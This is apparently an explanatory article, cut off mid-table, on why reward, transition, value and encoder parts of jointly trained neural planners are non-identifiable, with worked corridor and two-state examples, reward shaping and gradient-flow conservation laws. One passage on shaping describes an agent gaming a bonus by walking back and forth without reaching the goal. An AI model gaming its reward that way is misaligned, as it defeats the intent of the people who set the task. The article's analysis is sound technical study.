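# Non-identifiability of reward, value and transition components in jointly trained planners

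## How a planner is trained end to end, and what it means for a part to be identifiable

A planner chooses actions by working out where they lead and what reward they bring. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built neural networks that contain a planner. One part of such a network supplies the rewards, another supplies the rules by which actions change the situation, and a fixed calculation turns the two into a decision. The parts take names such as "reward" and "transition model" from planning theory. Training usually adjusts them together to reduce a single error at the output, but quite different combinations of parts can give the same output. When that happens, the parts are non-identifiable, which means that the true combination cannot be determined from any amount of the same kind of training data. A part called "reward" may therefore hold something other than reward.

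### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The textbook theory describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states s, actions a, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it acts well. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and acts well afterwards. An agent that knows Q can act well without knowing anything else, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

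Value iteration is a way to calculate V and Q. It starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeats one step, the Bellman update:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), then V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a).

The sum runs over all possible next states. With enough repetitions V converges to the true optimal values.

In this example, an agent can move left or right along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. Moving left from A leaves it in A. Moving from B to C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No other move gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

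| Update | Q(A, left) | Q(A, right) | Q(B, left) | Q(B, right) | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one update only B has any value, because only B is a single step from the reward. The second update carries that value back to A, discounted once: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third update changes the numbers for moving left but not V, so the calculation has converged, and the best move in both cells is to the right. Value spreads by one cell per update, so a longer corridor needs more updates.

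### From observation to loss

Doing this by hand requires knowing R and P already, but in a trainable planner the network produces them. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) presents an early and clear version of this design, and the corridor example is enough to explain it.

The input is an observation, such as a picture of the corridor with the goal marked. An encoder turns the picture into internal states, here three internal cells. From these the network computes a reward map, which holds one or more numbers per internal cell, and a transition model, which holds weights for where each action leads. Together these form an internal MDP. It need not be the real one, and Tamar and colleagues note that its rewards and transitions are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions in the task". The network then runs K Bellman updates on the internal MDP. In their grid-worlds,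 each update is a convolution, which slides a small window of weights over the map, followed by a maximum over actions. The weights in the window represent both γ and P. They chose K in proportion to the size of the grid, so that value could spread from the goal to every cell. A last layer takes the Q values at the agent's current cell and turns them into action probabilities.

Training aims to reduce a number called the loss. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of loss for such planners. One measures how far the output is from a correct action, which usually comes from an expert's demonstrations, and the other measures how far it is from a correct value, which usually comes from the rewards an agent collected while acting. In end-to-end training, backpropagation computes how either loss would change with each weight in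 the network, working backwards through all K updates into the transition model, the reward map and the encoder.

If the corridor planner learns from demonstrations, the data are "right" in A and "right" in B, and the loss depends only on the probabilities that the network assigns to those moves. The loss does not include the reward of 1, the fact that moving right from A leads to B, or the value 0.9. A reward map with 5 at the goal produces the same two moves. If the planner learns from values, the loss includes V(A) and V(B), but only their values after the last update, and there is still no target for the reward map or the transition model. Real rewards are used to compute the target for the final value, usually as a sum over several steps, but the loss does not compare them with the entries of the reward map.

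Current systems are still trained this way. The motion planner in *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) learns the coefficients of a differential equation and solves the equation to get a value function. Its loss is the squared difference between this value function and a reference. Gradients pass through the solver to the coefficients, but the training set has no reference values for the coefficients themselves. How far back to propagate the final error is a design choice. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes MPAIL2, a robot-learning system that plans with a reward inferred from demonstrations. Its encoder learns by predicting the next internal state. As a test, its developers also passed gradients from the reward and value losses into the encoder, rescaled so that neither kind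 of signal dominated.

### Fitting each part to its own data

The older way is to learn the model first and plan afterwards. Control engineers call the learning step system identification, and Moerland and colleagues treat it as ordinary supervised learning on records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With few states, counting is enough:

estimated P(s'|s,a) = n(s,a,s') / Σ n(s,a,s'),

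where n is the number of times that action a in state s led to s', and the sum runs over all the states that followed. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and a robot tries to move right from A fifty times. It reaches B forty times and stays in A ten times, so the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. The robot's reward estimate for a step is the average of what that step paid. Planning starts only once both estimates exist, and if the plan turns out badly, one can go back and check each of them against fresh records.

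*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) follows this order. Its agent builds a reward map by averaging the reward probabilities its model predicted at each place it visited over the last 50 bouts of experience. It builds a graph from the moves it observed in the same bouts, then spreads value over that graph alone.

Planners are trained end to end mostly because accurate models are hard to get. Tamar and colleagues point to robotic manipulation and locomotion, where model errors can badly damage the resulting policy, and argue that end-to-end training can reduce the effect of such errors. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) add in *TreeQN and ATreeC* that a model trained to predict whole observations uses much of its capacity on noisy backgrounds and other details irrelevant to the decision. A model trained only through the final decision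 can ignore those details, but the same freedom allows its reward, value and transition components to learn something other than what their names describe.

### Identifiable and grounded

Identifiability is a term from statistics. In *Parameter redundancy in discrete state‐space and integrated models*, Cole and McCrea (2016) call a model M non-identifiable if two different parameter settings, θ₁ ≠ θ₂, give the same model, M(θ₁) = M(θ₂). The simplest case is two parameters that appear only as a product.

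One of their examples is a yearly count of adult lapwings, a wading bird. The number of young birds that join the adults depends on productivity (chicks per adult) times the chance that a chick survives its first year, and neither factor affects the counts in any other way. Two chicks per adult with a survival chance of 0.4 therefore predict the same counts as one chick per adult with a chance of 0.8. More years of counting give a more precise estimate of the product, 0.8, but can't determine the two factors separately. Cole, Morgan and colleagues (2014) make the same point in *Does your species have memory?* about studies of marked animals, where survival and recapture at the last time point occur only as a product, however many animals the biologists mark.

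Ornithologists can sometimes separate first-year survival from productivity by also ringing chicks and recording which rings turn up on dead birds. If dead birds of all ages are equally easy to find, the ring records determine first-year survival, and dividing the product of first-year survival and productivity by this value gives productivity. If dead young and adult birds differ in how easy they are to find, the ring records by themselves can't determine first-year survival either. Cole and McCrea show that two data sets together can sometimes determine every parameter when neither could alone.

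In the corridor, suppose the only free numbers are the weight on the step from A to B and the reward for entering C. A training target of 0.9 for V(A) fixes only their product, so a weight of 0.9 with a reward of 1 fits as well as a weight of 0.45 with a reward of 2. Adding a second target, V(B) = 1, fixes the reward at 1 and therefore the weight at 0.9.

Exact recovery is often unnecessary. Adding 3 to every action value in a state changes no decision, so a planner trained on actions might identify those values "up to a constant", which would be enough for many purposes. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) develops such a standard for image classifiers in which one learned part extracts concepts and another infers the answer from them. The concepts may be reordered or renamed, as long as the renaming is reversible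 and the second part undoes it. A network may therefore swap the names of the digits 3 and 7 throughout, but it may not call every odd digit 1, because the original digits could not be recovered.

Grounding is different from identifiability. A part is grounded if training compares its output with the real quantity it is named after. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on TreeQN, a network that encodes a game screen, uses learned transition and reward functions to grow a small tree of possible futures, and backs up values from the leaves. Without extra losses, its parts learn only through the final Q value. The researchers added a penalty for the squared difference between predicted and observed rewards, and a moderate weight on this penalty improved the score on the Atari game Seaquest. A second penalty, on the difference between a predicted internal state and the encoding of the screen that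 actually followed, brought no benefit. That encoding is itself the output of a learned encoder, so this penalty grounds the state only in a loose sense. Their explanation is that predicted rewards also occur in the target for the main loss, so the reward penalty is consistent with that loss, whereas the state penalty doesn't help the network learn any part of the target.

A part can be identifiable without being grounded. The corridor's reward, for example, became identifiable once both cells had value targets. Grounding constrains a part only where there is data. If training compares a reward part with observed rewards in the cells an agent visited, the part can still take any value in the cells the agent never entered.

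### Right output, useful part, right label

People who report on these networks tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the output is correct, that a part is useful, and that the part represents what it is labeled as.

Tests on held-out data support the claim that the output is right in situations like those tested. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example of how narrow that range can be. A network must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, but it is trained only on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs. It can reach perfect accuracy on these pairs by extracting only the parity of each digit and subtracting one from the other. It then fails on every even–odd pair.

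A tree can improve the estimate of an action's value without being a readable plan. To show that a part is useful, one compares the network with a similar one that lacks it. In Seaquest, TreeQN with a tree one step deep scored 9,302, while a standard network without a tree scored 3,465. Widening the standard network raised its score only to 3,909, and deepening it only to 3,575. The planning structure and the reward penalty together therefore improved performance in Seaquest, though in another game, Frostbite, the tree did worse than the standard network. When Farquhar and colleagues examined the trees, they found that the agent frequently did not follow the highest-scoring branches and that the values made intuitive sense only some of the time. They concluded that the trees' interpretability was limited.

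Whether a label is right is the hardest of the three to establish, and the label itself is no evidence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats it. He argued that programmers who call a routine "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" are assuming what they ought to show, and advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mistake in a trained system. A driving network has the fixed rule that the car stops for a pedestrian or a red light, and it learns both concepts only from correct driving decisions. Its "red_light" concept may come to fire for pedestrians as well. Every decision is still correct, so measuring accuracy does not expose the error, but the network's explanation for stopping is false,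 and a formal proof that the car stops for "pedestrian" applies to the wrong concept. If engineers then add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may drive on with somebody in the road. Longer training does not fix such errors. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that sees two digits and learns only from their sum. It can read every pair that adds up to 10 as (8, 2), and since this already gives the best possible loss, ordinary gradient training has no mechanism for correcting it.

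Measuring the part directly does help. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* does this for MPAIL2 by checking how well the learned reward ranks whole episodes against their true returns. Late in training, the planner lost its advantage over the bare policy, but the reward's agreement with the true return had not dropped, so the paper could attribute the problem to the planner's search. Ranking episodes is a fairly coarse test, since a reward can order them correctly and still credit the wrong steps within each.

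The label "reward" matters to anyone who wants to inspect or change an agent's objective, because it suggests where to find it. An ordinary network doesn't store its objective in any particular place, whereas a reward map is an array that anyone can print and edit. However, the values in that array don't necessarily represent preferences. Suppose one cell contains −1. The demonstrators may have avoided that cell because it is dangerous, it may contain a wall that the transition model cannot represent, or the −1 may offset an error in some other part. The agent's moves can be the same in each case. A reader who takes the number for a preference may therefore be wrong about what the agent was trained to seek, and an engineer who raises it to 0 may get an agent that plans its route through a wall.

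## Changes to reward, transitions, values and encoder that leave the output the same

In the corridor from the previous section, a transition weight and a reward affected the output only through their product. A complete planner has many more numbers: a reward for every state and action, a probability for every possible next state, a discount factor, and the weights of an encoder. An output-preserving change alters two or more of these parts together without changing the planner's output.

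A planner trained to match correct actions can change in more ways without affecting the training loss than one trained to match correct values, because the choice of action usually depends only on the differences between the action values within a state.

### Reward against transitions and discount

The easiest way to see this exchange is to start from the action values and work backwards. Take any table of values Q(s,a), and let V(s) be the highest entry for state s. Now pick any transition probabilities P' and any discount factor γ' below 1, however wrong they are, and define

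R'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ' Σ P'(s'|s,a) V(s').

If a planner runs a Bellman update with R', P' and γ' on this V, the update adds back the sum that was subtracted to define R'. The result is Q again, so Q solves the Bellman equation of the wrong model.

It is also the only solution. Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state. Averaging over next states and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen that gap, and the discount shrinks it, so after one update the guesses differ by at most γ'd. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which contradicts this bound. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this property, called contraction, for the largest difference over all states. Value iteration on the wrong model therefore converges to Q from any starting point.

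*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on rewards and policies in language models, uses the same inversion with fixed transitions to construct a reward for any Q. If P' and γ' can also vary, the formula gives the reward that offsets their changes and leaves Q the same. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, Rawat and Rust (2026) state the consequence for an outside observer, who cannot determine the discount factor, reward and transitions from a policy without further restrictions.

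An example small enough to check by hand has two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the current state, "move" switches to the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, staying in A gives 0, and moving from either state gives −0.2. In a second model, called the frozen model, no action changes the state.

| State and action | True next state | True reward | Frozen next state | Frozen reward | Q in both models |
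|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | A | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, move | B | −0.2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | B | 1 | 2 |
| B, move | A | −0.2 | B | −0.8 | 0.2 |

In the true model, an agent that stays in B collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(B) = 2. Moving from A is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is more than staying is worth, so V(A) = 0.8. Staying in A is worth 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and moving from B is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

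In the frozen model, "move" in A gives a reward of 0.4 and leaves the agent in A, so moving repeatedly is worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8. "Stay" in A is worth 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In B, "stay" is worth 2 as before, and "move" is worth −0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. All four values are the same in both models, so training on any target for Q cannot distinguish them.

The rewards differ exactly where the transitions do. In truth, moving from A to B raises the value of the agent's position from 0.8 to 2, and after discounting, that gain is worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The frozen model has no such move, so its reward part contains the 0.6 instead, and a cost of 0.2 turns into a payment of 0.4. Somebody who printed the frozen reward map would conclude that the agent likes moving for its own sake when it is in A and hates it when it is in B. (What happens when an engineer acts on such a reading is a matter for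 a later section.)

The discount factor can also change if the reward changes to compensate. With γ' = 0, the formula gives R' = Q, so the rewards are 0.4, 0.8, 2 and 0.2, and the "reward map" is the table of action values. The transition model can then be anything, because the planner multiplies its contribution by zero.

However, once the transitions P and the discount factor γ are fixed, Q determines the average reward of each action. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows this one-to-one correspondence for a fixed policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves it for the optimal Q as well. The second paper lets rewards depend on the next state, so different rewards can have the same average. If an action succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 1 regardless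 of outcome has the same average as a reward of 1.25 on success and 0 on failure, and both give the same Q. This can't happen in planners whose rewards depend only on state and action, so the ambiguity in change one comes entirely from not knowing P and γ.

### Stopping after a few updates

All of this concerned the values that a planner reaches in the end. Real planners usually stop after some fixed number of updates K, and by then the true model and the frozen model may not have converged to the same place. Starting from V = 0, they give these values in state A:

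| Updates | True: stay | True: move | Frozen: stay | Frozen: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3375 | 0.7375 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

After one update, the best action differs between the two models. In the true model, the value of B reaches A only at the second update, whereas the frozen model's reward includes that value from the start. From the second update on, moving is the best action in both models, and the gap between their values for "move" halves with every update.

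The contraction argument shows in general that, after K updates from zero, a model's action values differ from their limit by at most γ^K times the largest |V|. With γ = 0.5 and K = 10, that factor is about 0.001, so the exchange is exact for most practical purposes. With γ = 0.99 and K = 20, it is 0.82, so the bound rules out very little. Rawat and Rust also note that this kind of iteration converges very slowly when the discount factor is close to 1.

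The reward can remain non-identifiable even when K is small. The formula for R' assumes convergence, but a planner with a fixed K can use slightly different rewards. In the frozen model, rewards of about −0.086, 0.314, 1 and −0.8 reproduce all four entries of the true model's values after exactly three updates. The match then holds only for K = 3. If both planners run for longer, V(A) rises to 0.8 in the true model and to about 0.63 in the adjusted frozen one, so changing the number of updates after training can expose a difference that the training loss could not.

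### Reward against value

People who train agents often add rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for each step towards the goal. But if stepping away carries no penalty, the agent can earn a high total reward by walking back and forth instead of reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. It uses a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for going from s to s' the amount

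γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

They proved that this bonus, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every MDP. If the agent travels in a loop, it loses whatever bonus it gained by moving to higher-potential states when it returns to lower ones. They also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the MDP.

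The proof takes one line. If the old action values were Q(s,a), try Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as the new ones. The best value in each next state is then V(s') − Φ(s'), and the Bellman update gives

R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) [V(s') − Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The terms in Φ(s') cancel. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their order and the differences between them stay as they were. (Some texts give Φ the opposite sign. In econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, the documentation of a software package for estimating rewards, the action values go up by Φ instead.)

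In the two-state world, let Φ be 0 in A and 1 in B. The four rewards become 0, 0.3, 0.5 and −1.2, in the order of the table above, and the action values become 0.4, 0.8, 1 and −0.8. The agent still moves from A and stays in B, but its reward for moving out of A has changed from −0.2 to 0.3, this time with correct transitions. If training supplied targets for the values, the loss would change because V(B) has dropped from 2 to 1, but a loss on actions would stay the same.

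Whether shaping leaves the choice of action unchanged after a limited number of updates depends on how the planner ends its calculation. Some planners, such as TreeQN, look a few steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards and then add a learned value for the last state. Over K steps, the intermediate shaping terms cancel and the discounted bonuses sum to γ^K Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0). If the learned value changes from V to V − Φ, the term for the last state cancels as well. For every K, this leaves only a shift of −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every action at the start and so doesn't change their ranking.

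The exchange is only approximate for a planner that always starts value iteration from zero, because it has no value part to adjust. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn by trial and error from the same experiences. One receives the shaping bonus, and the other receives no bonus but starts with action values that are higher by Φ. Both make identical updates, and if they choose actions by the differences between values, they also behave identically. Similarly, in value iteration, the values of a shaped planner that starts from zero equal those of an unshaped planner that starts from Φ, minus Φ. After enough updates the starting guess no longer matters, but with only one update, the shaped planner in the two-state example moves from A at once, while the original would stay.

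The extreme case is a potential equal to the true value function. The new value function is then zero everywhere, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out. In the example, the rewards become −0.4 and 0 in A, and 0 and −1.8 in B. If the planner starts from V = 0, the best action in each state is worth 0 after one update, so V stays at 0. Since the planner multiplies the transitions by this zero value, they can be anything, as can the discount factor and the number of updates, and the output still has the correct differences between actions. When only the policy matters, the trade between reward and transitions can therefore be exact for any K, but the reward map then already contains the finished policy and the planner does no planning.

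Rawat and Rust give the corresponding result for planners that use a smooth maximum and choose actions randomly, favoring better ones. For these planners, the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed probability of action a in state s, fits the behavior perfectly. Rawat and Rust call this estimator trivial and warn that it generally differs from the true reward.

### Encoder against everything downstream

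The parts after the encoder receive only its output, the internal state z. Let T be any invertible map on internal states, such as a relabeling, a rotation or a stretch. One can put T at the end of the encoder and have each of the later parts undo it:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | z = e(o) | y = T(e(o)) |
| Transition model | f(z,a) | T(f(T⁻¹(y),a)) |
| Reward | r(z,a) | r(T⁻¹(y),a) |
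| Value | v(z) | v(T⁻¹(y)) |

The new transition model converts y back to z, applies the original transition and converts the result to the new coordinates. After any number of steps, the new internal state is therefore T applied to the old one, and the predicted rewards and values are unchanged. This does not depend on convergence, so the output is exactly the same for every K.

Suppose the internal state is a position z on a line, an action a gives the next position z + a, and the reward is −z², which is highest at the origin. If the encoder doubles every position, so that y = 2z, then the next state is y + 2a and the reward is −y²/4. Every plan has the same reward as before, but the coefficient on squared distance has fallen from 1 to 1/4, and each action appears to move the state twice as far. Comparing the coefficients of two such networks is therefore meaningless unless one first aligns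 their coordinates.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an encoder trained separately from the planner. LeJEPA trains an encoder without labels by pulling together the encodings of related observations, such as neighboring video frames, and pushing the encodings as a whole towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. If the world's true variables also have such a distribution and change over time in a simple linear way, the best possible encoder recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. Planning in the rotated variables then yields the same actions at the same cost, provided the cost function doesn't depend on the rotation or is rotated along with the state.

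Klindt and colleagues work through a standard control problem in which the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, and the cost is zᵀWz plus a quadratic cost for the action. Under a rotation U, the matrices become UAUᵀ, UB and UWUᵀ. If the best action was −Gz for some matrix G, the rotated planner replaces G with GUᵀ and takes the same action, since −GUᵀUz = −Gz. Klindt and colleagues describe the remaining ambiguity as one consistent change of coordinates in the encoder, the transition model and the cost. They do not prove that training would find the right transition model for each action. In their theorem, a loss on the encoder pulls related encodings together. This penalizes every nonlinear distortion and leaves only linear maps T, which the Gaussian requirement then narrows to rotations and reflections. End-to-end training alone imposes neither condition.

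The change has to be consistent across steps, and a loss that covers only one step may not enforce this. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) analyzes a method in the style of MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with learned internal states. Rotating the internal state can leave costs unchanged, so a model that learns by predicting a single step may end up with different coordinates before and after the step, which the paper calls coordinate misalignment. In the earlier example on a line, a transition model that outputs −(z + a) predicts the next reward perfectly, because the square removes the sign. But after a further action b, it outputs z + a − b instead of z + a + b, so the second reward is wrong. The paper suggests predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates in some other way.

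The architecture also restricts T. In a grid-world planner that slides one small window of weights over the whole grid, the encoder can't scramble the cells at random, because no single window could then connect each cell with its former neighbors. Anything the designers fix in advance, such as a rule that reads the values at the agent's actual position, excludes more choices of T. A planner made of large unrestricted networks places few such restrictions on T.

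### Scale and sign of the reward map

The value iteration networks of Tamar and colleagues apply a learned filter to the reward map before it enters the Bellman update. The filter has separate weights for each action, and its output is added to that of another set of weights applied to the value map. The reward term is therefore a sum of products of reward map entries and filter weights. Multiplying the whole reward map by any nonzero number c and dividing the filter weights applied to it by c leaves every product unchanged. Every update then gives the same result, so this change too leaves the output exactly the same for every K.

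The number c can be negative. A map with 1 at the goal and −1 at a wall, read with a weight of 1, has the same effect as a map with −5 at the goal and 5 at the wall, read with a weight of −0.2. In the second map, the goal looks like the worst location. A network with several reward maps can also mix them without changing its output, as long as the mixing is reversible and the filter reverses it.

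A sign flip leaves the output the same only if it is undone before the maximum. Flipping all the action values and having the last layer flip them back fails, because the maximum of 2 and −1 is 2, while the maximum of −2 and 1 is 1, not −2. Scaling all the rewards by a positive number can leave the output the same, because it scales Q and V by that number at every update and the last layer can divide it out.

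This is the easiest of the four changes to guard against. One can inspect the filtered rewards as they enter the update, since they are the same for every c, or remove the freedom to choose c by fixing the filter weights. Neither measure helps against the exchange with the transitions, which alters the filtered rewards.

### Restricted rewards and different outputs

The frozen model works only because its rewards can differ between actions. If the reward depends only on the state, the two actions in A must have equal values in the frozen model, since they earn the same reward and lead to the same state. With such a reward, any difference between the actions' values has to come from the transitions.

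A variant of the two-state world shows how much this restriction can achieve. Let being in A pay 0 and being in B pay 1, whichever action the agent takes, with γ still 0.5. Then V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2, and in A staying is worth 0.5 and moving 1. If an action leads to B with probability p and to A otherwise, the expected next value is 1 + p. To produce the difference of 0.5 between the actions in A, a model with discount factor γ' needs

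γ' × (p for move − p for stay) = 0.5.

With γ' = 0.5 the probabilities have to differ by 1, which is only possible with the true transitions. The same calculation works in B, so here the Q values identify both the transitions and the reward. If the discount factor is unknown, other transitions and rewards can give the same Q values. With γ' = 0.8, for example, moving from A could reach B with probability 0.725 and staying could reach it with probability 0.1, if the reward in A is −0.38. Having more states usually also allows different transitions to give the same Q values. If three next states have values 0, 1 and 2, going to the middle one for certain has the same expected value as going to each of the other two with probability 0.5.

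Skalse and colleagues find that requiring the reward to depend only on the state also rules out most shaping potentials, but not all. A constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward and is always allowed in a world without terminal states. A reward map with one number per cell does not guarantee a state-only reward. In a value iteration network, each action has its own filter, so the reward that enters the update can differ between actions.

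When the transitions and discount factor are known, Q fixes the average reward of each action, as described above, but action probabilities alone leave one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents that choose actions at random but favor better ones. For a given policy, any value function is possible, and each one corresponds to exactly one reward. Their explanation is a count of unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the same freedom in terms of shaping, with the reward known only up to a potential.

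Even less information is available when the output is only the best action or only the state values V, because neither shows how much worse the other actions are. In the original two-state world, moving out of B is exactly as good as staying when the reward for moving is 1.6. At any lower reward, whether 1.5, −0.2 or −1,000, the best actions and both state values are the same.

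## How gradient descent settles on one division of work

Many combinations of rewards and transitions give a planner the same loss. The combination that training reaches depends on factors such as the starting weights, the learning rates and how each component is parameterized.

### One error for every part

If the policy is fixed, each state s has one reward R(s) and one set of transition probabilities P(s'|s). The values satisfy V = R + γPV, with V and R as lists of numbers and P as a matrix. Solving for V gives

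V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ for a pair of states u and s, written N(u,s) here, is the discounted number of visits to s that the model predicts for an agent starting in u.

Let e(u) be the error in the value of state u (the model's value minus the target), and let the loss L be half the sum of the squared errors. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂R(s) = g(s) and ∂L/∂P(s'|s) = γ g(s) V(s'), with g(s) = Σ e(u) N(u,s), summed over u.

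Both derivatives contain g(s), the output error carried back to state s. The transition derivative multiplies g(s) by γV(s'), where V(s') is the model's own current value. The real rewards and transitions influence training only through the targets.

In the two-state world from the previous section, the agent receives a reward of −0.2 for moving from A to B and then 1 per step for staying in B, with γ = 0.5. Suppose the true reward for moving is 0.8, so that V(A) should be 1.8, and the model's only error is that it still uses −0.2. Its V(A) is then too low by 1. A gradient step to correct V(A) nevertheless raises the rewards in A and B by equal amounts. If the transition weights are unconstrained, the step also raises the weights from A to B and from B to B by that amount, and the weights from either state to A by 0.4 times as much. These changes make V(B) too high. Later steps have to correct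 it, but they can do so by changing a different component from the one that introduced the error.

If the network forces its transition probabilities to add up to 1, then when a value estimate is too low, gradient descent shifts probability towards next states that the model already values above average, regardless of where the action actually leads. Only another loss can supply information about the real next state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) analyzes a loss that trains a model to predict the next internal state from the current one and the action. If the actions vary enough and the different signals meet a condition on how predictable they are, this loss identifies the internal state up to a rotation or reflection, along with the average transition for each action. If the actions vary too little, predictions can be accurate for the agent's usual behavior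 but much worse for other actions.

### A planner with one state

The smallest planner that shows the whole effect has one state, a reward r per step and a continuation weight c, which stands for γP. Its value is

v = r + cr + c²r + … = r/(1 − c).

With a target of 10, every pair on the line r = 10(1 − c) fits perfectly. For example, the reward r can be 1 with c = 0.9, or 5 with c = 0.5.

To see which pair training finds, take gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write u for 1 − c and e for v − 10. The loss is e²/2, and the two numbers change at the rates

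dr/dt = −e/u and dc/dt = −er/u².

Since u falls when c rises, du/dt = er/u². The rate of change of r² + u² is therefore

2r(−e/u) + 2u(er/u²) = 0.

The quantity r² + (1 − c)² stays constant during training. The pair (r, c) therefore moves along a circle around the point r = 0, c = 1 and stops where the circle meets the line of perfect fits. On that line r = 10u, where u = 1 − c, so training ends when 101u² = r₀² + u₀², where r₀ and u₀ are the starting values. From r = 1 and c = 0.5, the constant is 1.25 and training ends near r = 1.11 and c = 0.889. From r = 4 and c = 0.5, it is 16.25 and training ends near r = 4.01 and c = 0.599.

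If the true reward is 1 per step and the true c is 0.9, the first run looks like a success. But if the true reward is 5 and the true c is 0.5, the target is still 10 and the first run ends with the same r and c as before. A run starting from c = 0.5 would need a starting reward of about 0.87 to reach r = 1 and c = 0.9, and nobody could choose that number without already knowing the answer.

In both runs, c changes more than r. The derivative of v with respect to c is v times its derivative with respect to r, so c changes ten times as fast as r near the end. *Position* (2025) describes the same principle in ordinary networks, where one layer's weight controls how fast the other changes.

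*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) calls a quantity like r² + (1 − c)² a conservation law if gradient flow keeps it constant from every starting point and for every data set. Its simplest example is a product of two weights, u and v, for which u² − v² stays constant. The corridor planner has this form when only V(A) has a target, because its output is a transition weight times a reward. Starting from a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 1, it reaches the target of 0.9 with a weight of about 0.77 and a reward of about 1.16.

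Larger networks may have no such conservation law. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) derives all the conservation laws of several common building blocks. It finds none, apart from trivial constants, in networks with one hidden layer and the smooth activation functions GELU or SiLU. Attention layers do have them, as do SwiGLU layers, which multiply two learned signals together. A planner whose reward comes from a GELU network may therefore not conserve any simple quantity, but the result of training may still depend on the starting point, and the lack of a conservation law doesn't make the gradient depend on the real reward.

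### Learning rates, storage and weight decay

The same one-state planner shows how much ordinary training choices matter. Every run in this table ends with a value of 10 or very close to it, and every run outside the second row starts from r = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Training | Final r | Final c |
|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rates | 1.11 | 0.889 |
| Equal learning rates, starting from r = 4 | 4.01 | 0.599 |
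| Reward learns 100 times as fast | 3.61 | 0.639 |
| Continuation weight learns 100 times as fast | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Network stores c as a logit | 2.22 | 0.778 |
| Sign descent | 1.36 | 0.864 |
| Very weak weight decay, very long training | 0.10 | 0.990 |

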